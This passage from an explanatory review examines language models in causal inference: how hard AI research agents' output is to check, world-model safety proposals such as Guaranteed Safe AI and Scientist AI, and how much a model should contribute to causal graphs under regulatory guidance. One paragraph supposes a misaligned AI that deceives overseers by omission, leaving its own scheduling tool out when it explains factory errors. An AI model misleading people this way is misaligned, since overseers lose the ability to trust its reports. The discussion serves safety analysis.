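Reviewers can miss errors. Zhang and Li had language models grade the agents' work on the altered data. An agent that followed the reversed evidence had only about a 12% chance of getting a higher grade than one that ignored it, partly because the graders had the original answer key. Asking the graders whether the answer followed from the evidence raised this to over 70%. Miao and colleagues found that human reviewers can miss problems too. Nusrat and Nusrat blame fluent writing, which they say can hide how uncertain a claim is. This is plausible, but they base it on their own experience with Kosmos and didn't test whether readers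 trust a well-written report more than a plain one with the same content.

The amount of material also makes a run hard to check. A typical Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes to read each paper. At that rate, repeating all the work from a run of at most 12 hours would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. Checking should be faster than repeating, but few people would spend even a tenth of that time on it.

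Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 research systems had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or activity logs, which are needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems ran a closed loop. Only one of those nine had its results checked externally during the loop, and it was built before language-model agents.

How fast this gap will grow is much less certain. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) estimates that it could widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The estimate assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays the same. But longer tasks don't necessarily produce proportionally more claims, and software could do some of the checking.

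Only small studies have directly measured the errors that models share. In Zou and Liu's audit, Claude and Gemini made nearly the same errors about effect sizes. Three of Eulig's agents independently made the same mistake about early photons, and in Zhang and Li's study, a GPT grader was as unreliable as a Claude one. Agreement from a second model, even one built by another company, is therefore weak evidence that a causal claim is true.

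AI systems could also mistake AI-written papers that repeat their claims for confirmation. Suppose a system publishes the supplement claim and ten AI-written papers repeat it without any new data. If the next system counts each of the eleven papers as favouring the claim by 2 to 1, it will multiply the odds by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, when the evidence justifies a factor of 2 at most. Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented words supports one part of this cycle, the effect of repetition, but the whole cycle has not been measured.

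The last risk is that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Such a system could mislead people without stating anything false. If asked why errors at a factory have increased, it might mention staff turnover and a new supplier but not the AI scheduling tool that arrived in the same month. A reviewer who checked the stated causes would find that each was real. This too is an argument, and none of the studies described here observed it. In the closest evidence, Miao and colleagues found that agents tended to report analyses that fitted the beliefs they had been given, but those agents had no hidden aim.

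### Safety arguments that rest on a world model

Some researchers want to use explicit world models to make AI safer. A separate program would use such a model to predict the consequences of an AI's proposed action and block the action if the predicted harm were too great. Two well-known proposals of this kind have different requirements for the world model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a world model, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification or bounds the probability that it won't. The proof covers only what happens in the world model, so the model must include every future effect that matters to the specification and should overestimate these effects where it can't be exact. The model must also represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that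 can't be quantified.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5, where the safety proof covers every possible world and needs no particular model. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that human scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. They suggest that language models could write world models at level 2 or 3, or possibly 4. The accuracy of language models' causal claims would then matter directly for safety.

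One objection is that a proof about a world model doesn't protect people from dangers the model omits. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI will never recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, but the world model leaves out the drug's interaction with a common painkiller. The proof is valid, but patients who take both drugs are still in danger. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes a related gap, that a valid proof doesn't guarantee a correct translation of the original requirement into logic.

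Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately. The first is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37%, and reaching 99% would require ε to be about 0.001%. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and an estimate based on the model's own assumptions would miss the painkiller.

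The second reply is that an AI that could carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI could hold that picture in a form people can't read, while the model in the proof is much cruder. The third reply, which is better, is that every safety method depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and an explicit model at least lets people examine them. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make any particular one accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as still "challenging to construct".

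The other proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio et al. (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model consists of many possible causal theories, each with a probability based on the observations, and a second component uses them to answer questions. Because the system doesn't have to commit to one graph, a plausible theory that predicts serious harm still counts towards the estimated risk.

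*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the proposal, addresses two of the risks above. To deal with unreliable text, the system records most of what it reads as claims. It records a paper on the supplement as "these authors wrote that it prevents heart disease", and treats whether the supplement does so as a separate question. If the system identified eleven papers repeating one claim as copies, it could count them as one piece of evidence. The paper sets out what this sorting process must achieve but does not give a finished method.

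To deal with hidden aims, the training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that steering events towards serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, which training would be unlikely to produce by accident. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Both values are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should be small but haven't measured either for a real system.

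The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes. Safety in this argument is relative to what the data and the system's starting assumptions imply, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. Suppose doctors ask whether patients can replace their heart drug with the supplement, and every study the system has seen left out income. The system could honestly underestimate the risk of harm, and a guaranteed safe system with the same gap in its world model could prove that the switch was acceptable. If that model were open to inspection, a cardiologist would at least have a chance to notice that income was missing before any patient stopped taking the drug.

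## What part should a language model be allowed to play?

A cardiologist who notices that a causal graph leaves out income can add it. Researchers disagree about whether a language model should be allowed to do the same.

### Keeping the model out of the graph

Zheng and colleagues, who include Peter Spirtes, a co-inventor of the PC algorithm, take the strictest position. They would let a model summarise the data, explain methods, run software and help interpret results, but not supply arrows, directions, priors, constraints or causal conclusions.

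Their best argument is that when PC draws an arrow, a reader knows it rests on the data, the independence tests and assumptions such as faithfulness. If a language model has also contributed some arrows, the finished graph doesn't show which ones the data support. Smaller actions can have the same effect and are easier to miss. An agent might drop a variable, forbid an arrow because of something in the literature, or give an undirected edge a direction to make the graph easier to read.

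*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* allows language models a slightly larger role. Wu and colleagues argue that a model may guide the search for a causal graph but should not decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They support this with experiments on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

In some tests, six models read short texts and identified which events caused which. Several did worse when the text named the effect before the cause, especially if the causal wording was indirect. Irrelevant words or events between the cause and the effect lowered both precision and recall, and the models often chose an event mentioned nearby instead.

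Other experiments gave the models numerical data. With 100 rows of simulated data on three variables, the models were slightly better than guessing at identifying correlations and conditional dependences when the numbers had one or two significant digits, and no better than guessing when they had more. When the researchers added data to a GPT-4 model's prompts for 14 published networks, its F1 score rose on five and fell on nine.

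These are good reasons not to use such models as statistical software. But an agent can now run a correlation test in code instead of reading the rows, and a model can correctly state that sex at birth precedes height without reading any numbers.

Wu and colleagues also argue that there is no theoretical basis for language models to identify causes, because the models predict each word from the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes. This doesn't follow, because any joint distribution can be factored in any order, as the survey of drinking and sleep showed. Predicting words in sequence therefore doesn't limit what a model can learn. In their own example, rain wets the ground, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. A model could learn that, given wet ground, rain doesn't help predict whether people walk carefully.

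Their test of soft priors is more relevant to hybrid methods. They gave GPT-4's claims about 14 networks to a search that could overrule them, and it rejected few of the false ones. Carefully edited background text reduced the number of false claims, but the search was no better at rejecting the rest. One would expect this result from very strong priors, such as the 0.99999 in one of the methods they criticise, so it is weaker evidence against modest priors.

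Wu and colleagues propose using the model in an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes and combines candidate graphs. The model suggests changes and helps break cycles, while a standard score such as the BIC determines which graphs are kept. In tests on ten networks with 1,000 rows of data each, GPT-4's suggestions led to better graphs than conventional random changes. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as random changes.

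However, the model still makes decisions in this design. Before the search begins, it removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If the search cannot restore a pair, the model has in effect decided that there is no arrow. The Alarm network has 46 arrows. If the model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing each connected pair, it would have a 91% chance of losing at least one true arrow, and more data would not restore it. Hiremath and colleagues' method, in which the model only chooses the order of the tests, follows the non-decisional rule more closely.

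### The case for using a fallible source

Builders of hybrid methods argue that an unreliable source can still be useful if they weight it according to its reliability. Li and Russo note that experiments could settle causal directions but are costly and often unavailable. A researcher who has to decide now whether to adjust for socioeconomic position must assume a causal direction. If a model is right about such questions 80% of the time, ignoring it doesn't make the researcher's choice more objective.

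This position also addresses the worry about mixed evidence. *KG-SoftMAP* treats a model's claims as one possible source of a prior that data can revise. In a Bayesian calculation, the prior and the evidence from the data are separate terms, and a program can save both. In the earlier example of a false arrow, the model's prior added 2.2 to the log odds and the data subtracted 5. A reader who distrusts the model can remove the 2.2. A hard constraint adds no separate term that a reader could remove, so the researcher has to rerun the analysis without the constraint.

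Researchers most need a language model when their data do not determine the direction of a causal link. The argument for trusting the model is weakest in these cases, because its accuracy is hardest to estimate.

### A critic of study designs

*Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies* (Alaa, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that the model criticise a study's design and leave the researcher to fix it. A mistaken criticism usually wastes some of the researcher's time, but a wrong arrow in a causal graph can change the estimate without anyone noticing.

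They tried GPT-4 on three medical questions. One question came from studies that wrongly suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, greatly reduce the risk of cancer. Those studies suffered from immortal time bias, which arises when a study counts follow-up time in which the outcome could not have occurred. Suppose statins have no effect and 1% of people develop cancer each year. A five-year study counts people as statin users only if they have taken the drug for two years without getting cancer, but includes those two years in their follow-up. Users then have three years in which a cancer can count and non-users have five, so statins appear to reduce cancer by about 40%.

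GPT-4 read one of the published studies and correctly identified its definition of statin use as a possible problem. In another test, it examined a graph from an observational study of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid. The treated and untreated groups began to differ on the first day, before the drug could have worked, and GPT-4 suspected confounding.

In both cases, though, the prompt had told the model what kind of problem to look for. Without such cues, its answers were usually generic. Alaa and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the answers reflect the model's ability or only its memorisation of published studies. They warn that researchers could rely too heavily on convincing but wrong advice, and call for user studies and randomised trials of such tools.

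Existing guidance could supply the cues. NICE's *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects*, from the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, tells researchers to start follow-up when patients become eligible and receive treatment. It also generally favours comparing new users of a drug over including people who have already taken it for some time. Including long-term users made hormone replacement therapy appear to protect against heart disease in observational studies, but a large trial later found that it raised the risk. A researcher could have the model check a protocol against each of these recommendations in turn.

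### Is a human's approval enough?

One objection to the strict view is that human experts also supply untested assumptions. An expert's hunch is not better evidence than a model's claim merely because it came from a person. Zheng and colleagues accept decisions by users and experts as grounds for an arrow, but 50 of the 72 published medical graphs in the review described earlier had no stated grounds for their arrows.

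Unlike a language model, an expert may know things that nobody has written down. In the workshop on online consultations, only the experts thought of patients' level of English and digital literacy. Many research teams also consult the same few models, so one error could enter hundreds of studies. Experts who have read the same papers can also share mistakes, but they at least have different patients and colleagues. It is therefore sensible to ask for the grounds of every arrow, whether an expert or a model proposed it.

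Another objection to the strict rule is that it has a large exception. Zheng and colleagues allow a model's suggestion into the analysis once a user or expert has explicitly adopted it, and the discovery algorithm then treats it like any other constraint. The person who approves an arrow becomes responsible for it, but their approval makes the arrow more likely to be right only if they can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

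Suppose that 60% of a model's suggested arrows are right.

| Reviewer | Right arrows accepted | Wrong arrows accepted | Share of accepted arrows that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject well | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| Finds most suggestions plausible | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The second reviewer reads every suggestion and rejects some, but adds almost nothing. A team could find out which kind of reviewer it has by mixing known false arrows into the list. If the reviewer accepts 15 of 20 of these, their approval of the other arrows is weak evidence that those arrows are correct. It would also help if reviewers drew their own graph before seeing the model's, so that its suggestions don't influence their draft.

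### Five criteria for an assistant

Zheng and colleagues built causal-learn+, an online platform for causal discovery, around five design criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | How causal-learn+ applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keep the model's suggestions out of the discovery calculation | Standard algorithms run the tests, search for the graph and orient the edges |
| Visibility | Show every assumption, data change and choice of method | The agent explains how an option, such as dropping a variable, could affect the graph |
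| Traceability | Link each result to its data, settings and decisions | The platform stores suggestions, user choices, settings, diagnostics and graphs separately |
| Reversibility | Let users inspect and undo steps that an agent supported | Suggestions and user choices remain distinct, so a user can revisit them |
| User approval | Stop background knowledge from silently becoming a constraint | A user or expert must approve each constraint |

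The platform's example uses nearly 20,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire with 50 statements, ten for each of five traits, such as extraversion. An agent can point out statements worded in the opposite direction from the others and explain why the analysis needs an algorithm that allows for hidden variables. The algorithm then finds hidden variables that link groups of answers. One group may look like conscientiousness, but the agent should present that name as a hypothesis, because the hidden variable behind it could also reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires.

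The example describes how agents could help, but it doesn't compare researchers with and without this help. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether agents reduce overinterpretation. They also say that models might take part in discovery itself if developers could train them to produce causal results with formal guarantees.

Even on this platform, an agent can influence the graph without suggesting an arrow, because it recommends which of about 20 discovery methods to use, and different methods can produce different graphs. The record therefore has to include the rejected runs, as it does when a graph is revised repeatedly.

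### A record for one arrow

Here is an invented record for an arrow in the study of heavy drinking and death. It uses the earlier risk ratios of 1.3 with adjustment for socioeconomic position and 1.6 without it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Socioeconomic position → heavy drinking |
| Proposed by | A language model; two epidemiologists had already drawn the edge but disagreed about its direction |
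| Model and prompt | Exact model version; 3 November 2026, 14:10; full prompt and reply saved; same direction in nine of ten repeats |
| Source cited | A study that measured income five years before drinking; an epidemiologist found and read it, and noted that it didn't adjust for parents' drinking |
| Tests | The two variables are associated in the data; the direction is untested, because one survey measured both and the reversed graph is equivalent |
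| Approved by | A named epidemiologist, on 5 November 2026, on the strength of the cited study |
| Result with the arrow | Risk ratio of 1.3, adjusted for socioeconomic position |
| Result with the arrow reversed | Risk ratio of 1.6, unadjusted |
| Result with the direction left open | Both estimates reported |

The nine matching replies count for little more than one. The cited study is better evidence, and a reader can look it up.

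If the researchers deleted the arrow, they would need another explanation for the association between socioeconomic position and drinking. Parents' drinking might affect both. If it affected death only through those two, adjusting for socioeconomic position would still be correct, and the estimate would stay at 1.3, whereas reversing the arrow changes it.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a health agency would act on any risk ratio above 1.2, it can act without settling the direction of the arrow. If its threshold is 1.5, the decision depends on that direction, which the study's data can't test, so it would be worth finding out whether people's incomes fell before or after they began to drink heavily.

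Writing such a record for every arrow would take a long time, but a program can first find the ones that matter. For a typical health graph with 29 arrows, testing the removal and reversal of each arrow separately would take at most 58 extra analyses. The team could then write full records for the arrows whose removal or reversal noticeably changes the estimate. The team should also try adding arrows between the 37 unconnected pairs, because leaving out an arrow is a causal claim too. Changing one arrow at a time can miss arrows that affect the estimate only when changed together.

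### What official guidance asks for

Current guidance covers some of this record. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* classes estimating treatment effects as a "higher-risk" use of AI. Companies that use AI for this should test how sensitive the results are, check them against other suitable methods and compare them with the available clinical evidence. They must declare that they used AI, explain how, including the human input, and remain accountable for what they submit. The document also calls for a "capable and informed human in the loop", and the reviewer who accepts 90% of wrong arrows would not meet that standard. It doesn't specifically mention confounders or causal graphs suggested by a language model.

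Under NICE's guidance on real-world studies, researchers should identify potential confounders before the analysis, through a transparent, systematic and reproducible process. It names published literature and expert opinion as the key sources, and recommends that researchers ideally include a causal graph. They may use machine learning to select variables, but should justify this and check that the selection fits their causal assumptions. Asking a chatbot once would hardly meet that standard, given how much GPT-4o's choice of confounders changed with the order of the answer options.

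*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, bases a model's risk on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, an AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, an AI checks how full medicine vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium. The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still described it as a draft in June 2026.

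The same reasoning could apply to causal assumptions, although those examples don't involve any. When a language model suggests an arrow for a causal diagram, repeating the analysis without that arrow would help measure the model's influence. An arrow that moves a risk ratio from 1.6 to 1.3 has more influence than one that leaves it unchanged.

The European and US drug regulators also agreed on ten broad principles, which appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). One is that companies should document their analytical decisions and the origin of their data so that others can trace and verify them. Another is that performance assessments should cover the whole system, including how people and the AI interact. For causal graphs, this seems to mean testing the reviewers together with the model.

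In January, the ICMJE (2026), a committee of medical journal editors, added a section on AI in publishing to its recommendations. Some journals have their own detailed rules. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy, from a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires authors who use AI for analytical work to describe it in both the abstract and the methods section. They should provide the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool and its version. An author who asked a model to choose confounders would presumably have to do this, and readers could then ask the model the same question.
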